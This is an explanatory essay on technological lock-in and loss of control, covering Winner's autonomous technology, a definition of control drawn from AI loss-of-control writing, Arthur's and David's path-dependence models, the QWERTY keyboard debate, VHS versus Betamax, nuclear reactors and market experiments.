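# Technological Systems Beyond Their Makers' Control: Path Dependence, Lock-in and Unintended Autonomy

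## What does it mean to lose control of a technological system?

A large technical system is a network of machines, organisations, rules and users that works only as a whole. A standard example is an electricity grid, which includes power stations, high-voltage lines and transformers, but also the companies that run them, the regulators who set prices and safety rules, and the millions of customers whose appliances all run at the same voltage. Power stations and appliances are both useless without the lines that connect them.

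Engineers, economists and philosophers have often described technological systems as out of control, even though people designed every part of them and keep them running. Some mean only that replacing the system would cost too much. Others mean that nobody directs the whole system, that it does things its builders did not expect, or that machines in it pursue goals of their own.

*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. More than half of the world's railways use a track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, largely because the engineer George Stephenson used a width he knew from coal tramways and later builders copied him. *Lock-in* is a state in which each participant would lose more by leaving a technology or arrangement than by staying, even if another would serve all of them better. A railway that changed its gauge alone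 would cut itself off from its neighbours' trains, and that loss is part of its *switching cost*. Economists trace much lock-in to *increasing returns*, which means that a technology becomes more attractive to new adopters as more people adopt it.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for the growing power of a maturing system to shape its surroundings and resist redirection. *Technological determinism* is the much broader claim that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Path dependence counts against the strong form of determinism, because if a small early accident can decide which technology prevails, the result does not follow from any inner logic.

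### Autonomous technology

People suspected that machines might escape their makers' control before any of these terms existed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve and overtake the people who tended them. In the mid-twentieth century, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul also described a loss of human control, but without living machines. He argued that *la technique*, his term for the totality of rational, efficient methods in every field of human activity, now grows by itself. Each advance makes several others possible, and anyone with up-to-date training can take the next step, so it hardly matters who does.

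In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner collected claims that technology is no longer under human direction and asked what, if anything, was true in them. "Autonomous technology" was his label for all of them. He thought the idea bizarre on its face, but was struck that level-headed people such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had held some form of it.

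Winner was impatient with writers who treat technology as an evolving species. He observed that they conclude humans no longer matter only because their categories left out conscious choice from the start. He took Ellul more seriously but faulted him for merging science with technique. Critics of Ellul often object that governments choose which research to fund. Winner replied that Ellul never denied such choices, only that they make any difference to the growth of technique as a whole. That claim is harder to refute or test.

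Winner argued that modern experience had cast doubt on three common beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is a neutral tool whose good or harm depends on the user.

His point about knowledge was that specialisation leaves each person understanding only a small part of the technology he or she depends on. Most people are helpless when a device breaks, and the expert who can repair it is a layman when it comes to the next one. This argument is persuasive about individuals but less so about engineers as a group, since somebody understands each part of a grid. It is strongest where nobody understands how the parts affect each other.

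Winner listed weapons systems, freeways, skyscrapers, and power and communications networks as technologies that seem to expand by their own momentum. He added that engineers had needed another layer of technology just to coordinate the networks they already had. Much of his evidence is testimony from writers, scientists and officials. It is good evidence that the experience of losing control was common, but it does not show how far any particular system was actually out of control.

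Winner argued that technologies are not neutral, because they favour some ends and crowd out others. Industrial machinery, for example, was not neutral towards the ideals of medieval society. People also tend to redefine what they want to suit the means at hand, a habit he named *reverse adaptation*.

George Kateb, another political theorist, had dismissed the theme as a stale fear of machines, and Winner knew that his critics would call it Frankensteinian. He answered by going back to Mary Shelley's novel. In the films, a criminal brain or a botched experiment makes the monster dangerous from the start, but in the book the creature is harmless when Victor Frankenstein brings it to life, panics, and runs out of the room. It follows him, smiles and tries to speak, and he flees again. Left alone, it learns language by eavesdropping on a family in a cottage. When the two meet again, more than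 two years later, the creature asks for a place among human beings and reminds Victor that a maker has duties. Victor agrees to build it a companion, then tears the half-finished female apart because he fears what she and her children might do. The creature kills Victor's bride only after this.

Langdon Winner read Frankenstein as a novel about things "created but not in a context of sufficient care". Victor first believes that his invention will be perfect and later that it is a disaster he can do nothing about, and both beliefs excuse him from looking after it. Winner thought that people treat ordinary technology in a similar way. They want to have the invention and be done with it, so they stop paying attention to how it works and what it changes.

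Zimmerman (2026), a venture investor writing in *Palladium Magazine*, reads the novel differently, finding in it a modern belief that technology corrupts by nature. He prefers the legend of the Golem, the clay figure of Prague that protected its community before it ran wild, and that people were able to stop. Winner is somewhat too kind to Shelley's creature. He calls its killing of a young boy unintentional, but in the novel it chooses the boy as its first victim on hearing the name Frankenstein. The order of events still favours Winner's reading, because the creature becomes malicious after its maker abandons it.

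The story can also mislead because Shelley's creature, unlike a freeway, has desires. Winner was aware of this. He wanted to carry over Frankenstein's neglect of his creation, and he regarded machines that come to life by themselves as a mistake of bad science fiction.

### What control consists of

Winner defined control as a dominating influence over something, or the power to hold it in check. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want to achieve. It argues that writers on artificial intelligence often warn about losing control but rarely define it. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner was not in control of winning. An *entity* is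 whoever sets the goal, which can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. A *system* is whatever the entity uses to reach the goal, such as a heater with a thermostat for someone who wants to keep an office at 20 degrees.

An entity needs four things to be in control, one of which is the ability to set and change goals. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and refuses to leave his planned route. He loses his larger goal, the holiday, because he won't give up a smaller one. A deadlocked parliament can't set a goal in the first place, because its members can't agree on one.

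The system also needs a working loop in which it senses the relevant part of the world, decides on a response, carries it out, and then senses what has changed. Any step can fail. A bus company that plans its routes only from its timetable app's data may overlook its elderly passengers, which is a failure of sensing. A doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic but get hold of it too late, which is a failure of intervention. Good decisions also depend on a reasonably accurate model of how the world will respond.

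Even a sound control loop fails if it lacks the capacity to meet disturbances. Chin and colleagues borrow this idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose *law of requisite variety* (1956) holds, roughly, that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this test, as does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. A powerful heater that its owner has set never to run at full output will leave the room just as cold as a weak one would, because unused capacity does not count.

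Finally, the parts must have goals that fit the whole. A delivery company relies on drivers who have their own aims, and it uses routes, schedules and bonuses to bring those aims close enough to the company's. The aims need to fit only where they affect the work, so a driver's wish to learn the guitar does not matter to the firm. Fit and capacity are in tension, because drivers with wide discretion can find a way round a closed road but can also do more things that the firm does not want.

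Loss of control is common on this definition, perhaps too common, since anyone who misses a flight has lost some. Chin and colleagues accept this. They hold that control comes in degrees and that nobody has it absolutely. They also answer a more radical objection, from the theorists Watson and Brezovec, that an outsider can disturb a social system but never command it. They reply that shaping conditions and incentives, as the delivery company does, is already a way of reaching one's goals and so counts as control. This seems right, but the definition is so broad that saying "control was lost" conveys very little unless one adds who lost it, over what, and how.

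People can lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it, which matters for the comparison with AI. For example, a court overwhelmed by fabricated evidence can no longer do its work, whether or not the software that produced the evidence has goals of its own.

### Four meanings of "out of control"

The four conditions help to separate four things that people mean by the phrase, although they do not match them one to one.

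A system can be too expensive to change, as wall sockets are. Any country could adopt a better plug, but it would have to replace the sockets in every building and the plugs on every appliance, so in practice countries keep the design an earlier generation chose. In other respects sockets are entirely under control. A standards committee is responsible for the design, the sockets do what their designers intended, and they have no aims of their own.

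A system can operate without anyone steering it. For example, people who cut the corner of a park lawn often wear a bare track into the grass. Each walker chooses only their own route, and none decides that the park should have a path. No person or organisation has set a goal for the whole, so there is no control loop to carry one out. The track is a small case of *unintended autonomy*, meaning system behaviour that no person chose and that continues without anyone's decision. The term does not imply that the system has goals. A gardener could have predicted the track and could remove it with a fence and some grass seed.

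Unforeseen behaviour is different from loss of control. If someone who has never used a microphone puts it in front of its own loudspeaker, the sound from the speaker enters the microphone, comes out louder, enters again, and soon fills the room with a howl. Chin and colleagues use this as an example of decisions that work against their intended goal, where the "decision" is the fixed rule that turns quiet sound into loud sound. Both devices work as built, and the person in charge of them can easily move the microphone to stop the howl.

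Losing control can also mean that a system acts on goals its makers did not give it. Suppose a family trains its dog to ring a bell when it needs to go out, and the dog starts ringing it because it wants to chase squirrels. The dog is now using its training for its own purpose. After a week the family expects this, is still clearly in charge, and can take the bell down. Of the four meanings, only this one requires something in the system to have goals that conflict with what its makers wanted.

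Real systems can be out of control in several of these ways at once, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their own conditions overlap. But evidence that a system is out of control in one way doesn't show that it is in another. For example, a city may be unable to pay for moving its motorways even though motorways have no purposes of their own, and a machine that has its own purposes may still be easy to unplug.

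### Whose control?

Chin and colleagues insist that control always belongs to someone and is always exercised at some level. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The makers of a system and the society that lives with it can therefore lose control separately. Makers lose control when they can no longer get the system to do what they intend, and society loses it when people can no longer choose what they want from the arrangements they live under, or can no longer get it.

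A bus company that cuts its quiet routes only to save money achieves its goal, but elderly passengers who can no longer get to the shops lose some control over their lives. Conversely, when a regulator orders a toy maker to recall a dangerous toy, the maker loses control of its product while the public keeps control. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation. It concerns society's control, so it could hold even if no AI company ever lost control of its own models.

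Mixing up the two can be convenient for those in charge. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy whom Winner quotes, disliked all talk of people in the grip of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he wanted his readers to look for the officials who made the decisions. His worry was justified, since Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had cited runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejected Speer's excuse and granted that criticisms like Melman's made a great deal of sense. But he also cited a presidential panel that examined the US Department of Defense in the late 1960s and often could not find the officials who made the important decisions, even though it looked for them.

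## How can a small early lead become permanent?

A market can settle on one technology without anyone deciding that it should. In the 1980s, the Stanford economists Paul David and Brian Arthur explained how this can happen. David told the history of the typewriter keyboard, and Arthur built a small mathematical model of two technologies competing for the same users. Both explanations start from increasing returns.

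### Where increasing returns come from

Things often become more expensive as they become more popular. Hydroelectric power, for instance, costs more as it spreads because engineers run out of good dam sites. Many technologies instead become more attractive as more people use them, for four common reasons.

One way an early lead can become permanent is by spreading fixed costs over more users. A railway pays for its track whether it runs ten trains a day or a hundred, so each ton of freight costs less as traffic grows. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Brian Arthur imagined road and rail starting with similar costs. A new industrial region or some timely lobbying sends extra freight to one of them, its costs fall, and more customers switch to it. The other gets too little investment. Which one wins could differ from country to country.

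Learning has a similar effect. Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once engineers had experience with designs that had flown, and later buyers benefited.

A product has network effects when each user benefits from other people using it too. The owner of a video recorder could swap tapes only with friends whose machines took the same format, and rental shops stocked more films in the more widely owned formats.

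Expectations can matter even before a technology has a lead. A student choosing a typing course in 1890 had good reason to learn the keyboard she thought employers would own in ten years. If enough students and employers made the same guess, their choices would make it correct.

### The typewriter keyboard

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States could not have had many more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival makers soon found ways to avoid the jamming, and some sold a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose main row of ten letters could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without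 typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributed this to three conditions. The first was *technical interrelatedness*, meaning that a typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its keyboard. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used the Remington layout from the start. Employers bought the machines but had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another job.

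The system as a whole also had *economies of scale*. As employers bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and the growing number of QWERTY typists gave employers more reason to buy the machines.

The last condition was *quasi-irreversible investment*. Trained typists could not easily learn a new layout, but manufacturers could by then fit a different keyboard at little cost. So the manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists. This larger system of manufacturers, employers, typists and schools had developed without a designer, and no one was in a position to redesign it.

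David believed the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard, but other economists dispute this. His three conditions explain why a keyboard stays in use, whether or not it is a bad one.

### Arthur's model

Arthur wanted to know what happens in general when technologies with increasing returns compete. He set out his model in the 1983 working paper and published a revised version in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. There are two equally common types of adopter: R, who prefer A, and S, who prefer B. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more to them on the day:

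| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are the values each type would place on the technologies if nobody else used them, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The terms r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to a technology's value for each type. Both are positive when there are increasing returns.

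An R adopter will choose B over A once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. An S adopter will choose A over B once A's lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s. Beyond either threshold, every new adopter chooses the leader, which increases its lead.

Suppose that each type values its favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The preference is worth 2, so a lead of 20 cancels it and a lead of 21 outweighs it. Until then, every R adopter chooses A and every S adopter chooses B, and each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss.

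It takes 441 adopters on average to reach a lead of 21 from an even start. To see why, call the current lead *d*. The next adopter changes it to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of the squares of those two numbers is *d*² + 1. So the square of the lead grows by one per adopter on average. It starts at 0 and has to reach 21², which is 441. (This assumes that people who value the two equally, at a lead of exactly 20, stay with their favourite.)

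A market that locks in after 441 adopters has split 231 to 210, so the winner has only 52 per cent of users when its victory becomes certain. After another 1,000 adopters, all of whom choose the winner, it has 85 per cent.

Lock-in itself is certain because the lead cannot stay between the two thresholds forever. From any point between them, 41 R adopters in a row would lock the market in to A. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any given 41 arrivals, but its chance is not zero, so it will happen eventually if people keep arriving. Ordinary ups and downs nearly always carry the lead to a threshold much sooner.

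*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, relates the model to the "gambler's ruin", a classic problem in probability. Two players start with 21 coins each and bet one coin on every toss until one runs out. A player's chance of winning is always their share of the 42 coins. So A wins half the time from an even start, and two times in three with a lead of 7. Someone who knew everybody's preferences exactly could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

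Arthur's "small events" have causes, but he treated them as chance because they lie outside the observer's knowledge. An example is the day a particular person's old machine breaks. He called the process *non-ergodic*, which means that these accidents do not average out over time.

Small subsidies soon stop working after lock-in. In the worked example, a payment of just over 0.1 would persuade an S adopter to choose B when A's lead is 21, but the payment would have to exceed 8 when the lead is 100.

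### The Pólya urn

In Arthur's model, an early lead doesn't affect anyone's choice until it crosses a threshold. The *Pólya urn*, a standard example in probability theory that David also used, models the case where every choice influences the next one.

An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is maroon, the chance of drawing maroon next time rises from one half to two thirds. In an urn that already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more maroon ball raises the chance by only about half a percentage point. The first few draws therefore have far more influence than later ones, and the proportions settle as the urn fills.

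The proportions of colours in these urns can settle at any value. Page (2006) notes in *Path Dependence* that one urn might end up 80 per cent maroon and another 63 per cent. This adds to Arthur's result by showing that an early lead can become permanent without eliminating the rival.

For one colour to take over completely, the leader's chance of being drawn must exceed its share of the urn. If a colour with 60 per cent of the balls had a 70 per cent chance of being drawn, for example, its share would tend to grow. David used a more general urn of this kind to model the keyboard market, citing a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues that one colour's share will then approach 100 per cent. As before, nobody can predict which colour will win.

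Page also pointed out that the order of the draws makes no difference in a Pólya urn. Drawing three maroon balls and then a brown one leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing the brown one first, and each sequence has a probability of one in twenty. He named this *phat dependence*, an anagram of "path", because past events matter regardless of their order. Order does matter in Arthur's model. If 21 R adopters arrive before 21 S adopters, the market locks in to A, but if the S adopters arrive first, it locks in to B.

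### How good choices can lead to a bad result

Neither technology in the worked example is better than the other, so it does little harm if either wins. Arthur's 1989 paper also contains a payoff table in which the choice does matter. Everyone in this example has the same preferences, and B starts out worse but improves three times as fast:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
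|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That makes A slightly better, so the next person chooses it too, and so does everyone after that. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 if people had chosen it from the start, but it is still worth 4 because nobody has chosen it.

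Each person here made the best choice available at the time. But anyone who chose B early would have improved it for others while bearing the disadvantages alone.

### When the result fails

With constant returns, earlier adoptions don't change a technology's value to later adopters, so R adopters always choose A and S adopters always choose B. One technology may get ahead by luck, but its lead grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions, a typical lead is about 100, or a split of 5,050 to 4,950, and the shares get closer to equal as more people adopt.

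Diminishing returns pull the shares together. If each earlier adoption in the worked example subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, everyone would choose the technology that was behind whenever the lead exceeded 20. For this reason, Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market.

A more serious problem for the model is that the certainty of lock-in depends heavily on benefits that keep growing, and most learning must slow down eventually. Arthur acknowledged that two technologies could share the market if returns level off. Suppose that in the worked example the benefit of earlier adoptions stops growing at 1.5, after fifteen adopters. It can never outweigh a preference worth 2, so lock-in never happens. If the benefit stops growing at 3, after thirty adopters, a technology can still lock in, but it has to get 21 ahead before its rival has ten adopters. That would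 happen in fewer than two markets in a thousand, and in the rest both technologies would survive.

Increasing returns don't always leave the winner to chance. Page constructed an urn model in which both colours have increasing returns, but one colour's are so much stronger that it always wins.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people would often avoid the bad result in Arthur's table. The value of some technologies, such as video formats, depends on how many people eventually use them. If everyone choosing such a technology knows the table and expects more than thirty adopters, they can see that B will be better, and Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that they would all choose it.

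Even someone who knows the table will choose A if they expect everybody else to, since a lone user of B gets only 4. To choose B, people also need some reason to believe that the others will, such as an agreement or a public announcement. Arthur suspected that expectations would usually make lock-in more likely, because a belief about which technology would win could be self-fulfilling even if it had little basis.

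Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why anyone would adopt a technology first if its value depended only on earlier adopters, since everyone would do better to wait. Arthur had ruled out waiting by assuming that people must replace a machine as soon as it wears out.

Their most practical objection is that Arthur assumed nobody owns either technology or can set its price. An owner of B could pay people to adopt it early and charge later users more. On the figures in the table, it would cost about 63 to compensate the first twenty adopters of B for giving up A, and B would then be as attractive as A was at the start. If the owner waited until 100 people had chosen A, it would have to compensate 54 adopters, at a cost of about 435. The owner of A could offer subsidies too, but would have less to gain from winning.

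Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that a lasting, avoidable mistake requires someone who knows of a better alternative and yet fails to profit from it. The argument is strong for patented products, as long as the owner recognises the advantage early and can raise the money. It is much weaker where nobody can own the better alternative or charge for it, as with the side of the road people drive on.

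### From markets to institutions

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's reasoning to institutions such as constitutions and pension systems, which nobody owns either. They are expensive to set up, people learn to work within them, and each person's best course depends on what others do and are likely to do. Over time, people make plans and build organisations that would lose a great deal if the rules changed.

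American health insurance is a good example, taken by Page from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Roosevelt's New Deal brought in public pensions but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls prevented firms from offering higher pay but allowed them to offer benefits, so employers used health cover to compete for workers. Unions and workers came to expect it, and more employers offered it. Page warns against attributing all of this to increasing returns. The wage controls mattered because they closed off the option of higher pay, and a health system that catered to firms also made individual insurance less attractive.

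Pierson thought politics corrects poor outcomes less readily than markets do. A company with a worse product usually loses customers to its competitors and can see fairly quickly from its profits that something is wrong. Public institutions seldom face such competition, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result. Politicians also have short time horizons. The drawbacks of a reform may appear before the next election and the benefits long after it.

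People who create political institutions often make them hard to change, because they want to bind their successors. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Those in power can also change the rules in their own favour, so that an early political advantage grows.

Governments do have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at once. A government can move all drivers to the other side of the road on the same night, whereas a driver who switched alone would crash. Political success can also provoke resistance. Page illustrates this with an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the proportions always return to half and half. Pierson's argument fits employer health insurance well, because the insurance gained supporters as it spread, but less well where each victory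 brings out more opponents.

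## Have worse technologies really won?

Arthur's model shows how a market could settle on the worse of two technologies, but not how often real markets have done so. To find out, economists need cases where people could have had a better technology, and a way to measure how much better it was. Economists have argued longest over the typewriter keyboard.

### The typing tests

When David discussed QWERTY's faults, he was comparing it with a layout that August Dvorak, a professor, and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Its devotees came to hold most of the world's speed-typing records. By the 1980s, Apple was selling a computer that could switch between the two layouts and advertising Dvorak's as 20 to 40 per cent faster. David's best evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which had apparently shown that a typist's extra output paid for the retraining within ten days of full-time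 work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. The Navy study was weak evidence that August Dvorak's keyboard was better. Dvorak owned the patent on it, and during the war he was the Navy's chief time-and-motion expert. He apparently oversaw the experiments, but the official report did not mention his role. The report also gave too little detail to show whether the comparison was fair. Most people type faster after weeks of practice on any keyboard, so a fair test has to give similar typists the same practice on QWERTY.

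In 1956 the US General Services Administration commissioned Earle Strong to find out whether federal typists should switch from QWERTY to the Dvorak keyboard. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, he retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to get back to their old speed. He then gave a second group of equal ability speed training on QWERTY while the first group continued with Dvorak. The Dvorak typists improved less and were less accurate. Strong recommended more training on QWERTY instead of a switch, and most employers lost interest in Dvorak.

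Dvorak's supporters accused Strong of favouring QWERTY. His test also had only ten typists in each group. If improvement varied by about ten percentage points from one typist to the next, the two groups' averages would often differ by four or five points by chance, so he could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

Later research suggests the advantage may be about that size. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three ergonomic studies in which typing on Dvorak's layout was faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, and took them to show no clear benefit. "Almost no evidence" seems too strong when all three studies found Dvorak faster, but the gains are far below Apple's 20 to 40 per cent.

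A 5 per cent gain in speed takes a long time to make up for retraining. If a typist loses 100 hours getting back to her old speed and then becomes 5 per cent faster, she has to type for another 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to recover them.

A child who has never typed can learn Dvorak's layout without having to regain an earlier typing speed. Most computers now offer the layout in their settings, yet few people choose it. Perhaps the gain is too small to outweigh minor nuisances such as having to use a colleague's QWERTY keyboard, or perhaps most people have never heard of it.

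None of these tests can show that typewriter makers chose wrongly in the 1890s, since Dvorak's keyboard did not exist for another forty years. That would require evidence that the Ideal keyboard, or another layout of the time, was better. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for David's view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's course. The two findings are compatible because a layout can solve a problem well and remain in use after that problem has gone.

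### Which mistakes count as market failures?

In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis complained that economists were using "path dependence" for three different claims, and that good evidence for the two weaker claims was making the strongest one look plausible.

In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a man who parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to start that way. In *second-degree* path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know and later discover that something else would have been better. A family might buy a house on a quiet lane years before anyone thinks of building an airport nearby. They would regret it, and moving would be expensive, but nobody could have given them better advice at the time.

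*Third-degree* path dependence is an avoidable error. People end up with the worse option even though someone knew, or could have found out, that another was better, and there was a feasible way to bring it about.

Liebowitz and Margolis held that only an avoidable error shows that a market has failed. The family's error was unavoidable, because a government planner advising them on where to live would have known no more about the airport than they did. Under the feasibility condition, staying put does not count as an error if getting everybody to switch would cost more than they would gain from switching.

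They read David's 1985 article as claiming that the industry's error was avoidable. He had written that "decentralized decision making" held the industry to the wrong system, which implies that a central decision could have corrected it. He had also repeated the Navy's figure of ten days, and if that were accurate, employers were ignoring an easy profit.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey made the same point by asking why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this argument circular. In his view, it amounted to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. He added that a course of action can be unprofitable for each firm in its present situation and still be best for all of them together.

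David was right that the argument is circular as a general proof, but McCloskey's question is a good test of the keyboard case. A company with 3,000 typists could buy the machines and run the training without waiting for anyone else. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, some large employer would probably have done it. The test is much weaker if the advantage was 5 per cent, since many typists would leave for other jobs before the company had recovered its costs.

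David also objected that the sceptics had placed the burden of proof on him. They wanted him to show that the losses from path dependence were large, and he asked why they should not have to show that the losses were small. Either task requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, and he did not think the sceptics had built one.

David proposed a more modest standard. To establish path dependence, a historian has to show that several stable paths were once open and that nobody chose among them with the later consequences in mind. The outcome could emerge from many separate decisions, or one powerful buyer could make the choice for unrelated reasons. To call the result a market failure, David also required evidence that increasing returns had stopped prices from guiding people to the best outcome.

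QWERTY can be path dependent by this standard even if it is a perfectly good keyboard. That makes David's position much easier to defend, though less striking than it was in 1985.

### Video recorders

Liebowitz and Margolis found little sign that buyers gave up a better picture when they chose VHS over Betamax for home video, though the story is often told as another victory for the worse product. In four reviews, the magazine *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the other. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its first cassettes were the size of a paperback and held one hour, whereas JVC's VHS used a larger cassette that could hold more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS overtook Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer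 except Sony had adopted it. Network effects probably helped VHS drive Betamax out of the market, but they had not protected Sony's early lead against a product that could record a whole film.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use *light-water reactors*, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine graphite with a gas coolant. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

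In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explained why light-water reactors prevailed over other designs. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and developed the light-water design. When the United States needed a civilian power station quickly, its engineers already had experience with that design, and the first large American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of the naval programme. Government support and further orders then gave the manufacturers more experience.

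By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design was still a serious competitor. This case fits David's standard better than the keyboard does. The navy chose light water deliberately, but for its submarines, with little regard for cheap civilian electricity.

It is much less clear whether the world ended up with a worse reactor. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. But the main alternative, the gas-graphite reactor, did get a chance. According to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make it the world's standard. The last sale was to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. American money and experience gave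 light water a large advantage, but it is hard to argue that everyone simply overlooked gas-graphite.

Anyone who compares working power stations with a design that nobody developed commercially is comparing known faults with expected virtues. Liebowitz and Margolis raised a similar objection to Arthur's suggestion that electric cars might have been the wiser choice in 1900. Nobody can know how good batteries would have become after ninety years of heavy investment, they replied, so the claim can be neither proved nor refuted.

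A model Cowan published in 1991 helps explain why such evidence is missing. In the model, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about how good it is. If buyers stop trying the alternatives, they never find out whether one of them was better. A central planner could avoid this by paying for experiments that no single buyer would fund. But governments had a leading role in developing reactors, so if the wrong design did win, the market was not the only cause.

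### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which option is worse, give it a head start, and repeat the contest many times, whereas they can't rerun the 1890s to see whether another keyboard would win.

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Hossain and Morgan had laboratory participants choose repeatedly between two competing *platforms*, products such as auction sites that bring their users together. One platform was inferior, but in some contests it had a substantial head start. Participants never got stuck on it in sixty contests, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of such lock-in existed mainly in the minds of theorists.

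This goes too far, because a laboratory participant can change platforms without spending 100 hours relearning how to type. The result also depends on details of the payments. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, first confirmed that groups nearly always moved to the better platform, even when the worse one had begun as a monopoly. Heggedal then raised some of the payments for outcomes in which the group failed to settle on one platform. The tendency to choose the better platform disappeared, although the change did not affect which platform was better, which was the safer choice, or how much participants could be sure of earning.

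*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reported a later experiment in which markets again moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. Together, these studies suggest that people can often escape a worse option when they can see that it is worse and can leave easily, but they do not show that people always will.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied a market where quality is harder to judge. They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The others, in eight separate groups, could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group began with the same songs and no downloads, so the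 researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

Different songs won in different groups. One called "Lockdown" came 26th among the people who chose independently, but first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. When the site also listed songs in order of popularity, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

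In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then showed some of 12,207 new participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real as people acted on it, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

The music market is an imperfect model of technology. A song sounds the same however many people own it, and nobody had to give up one song to download another. The experiment therefore tests the influence of other people's choices without the switching costs that keep typists on QWERTY. It supplements the historical cases with direct evidence that the same starting point can lead to different winners, most easily when the candidates are of similar quality.

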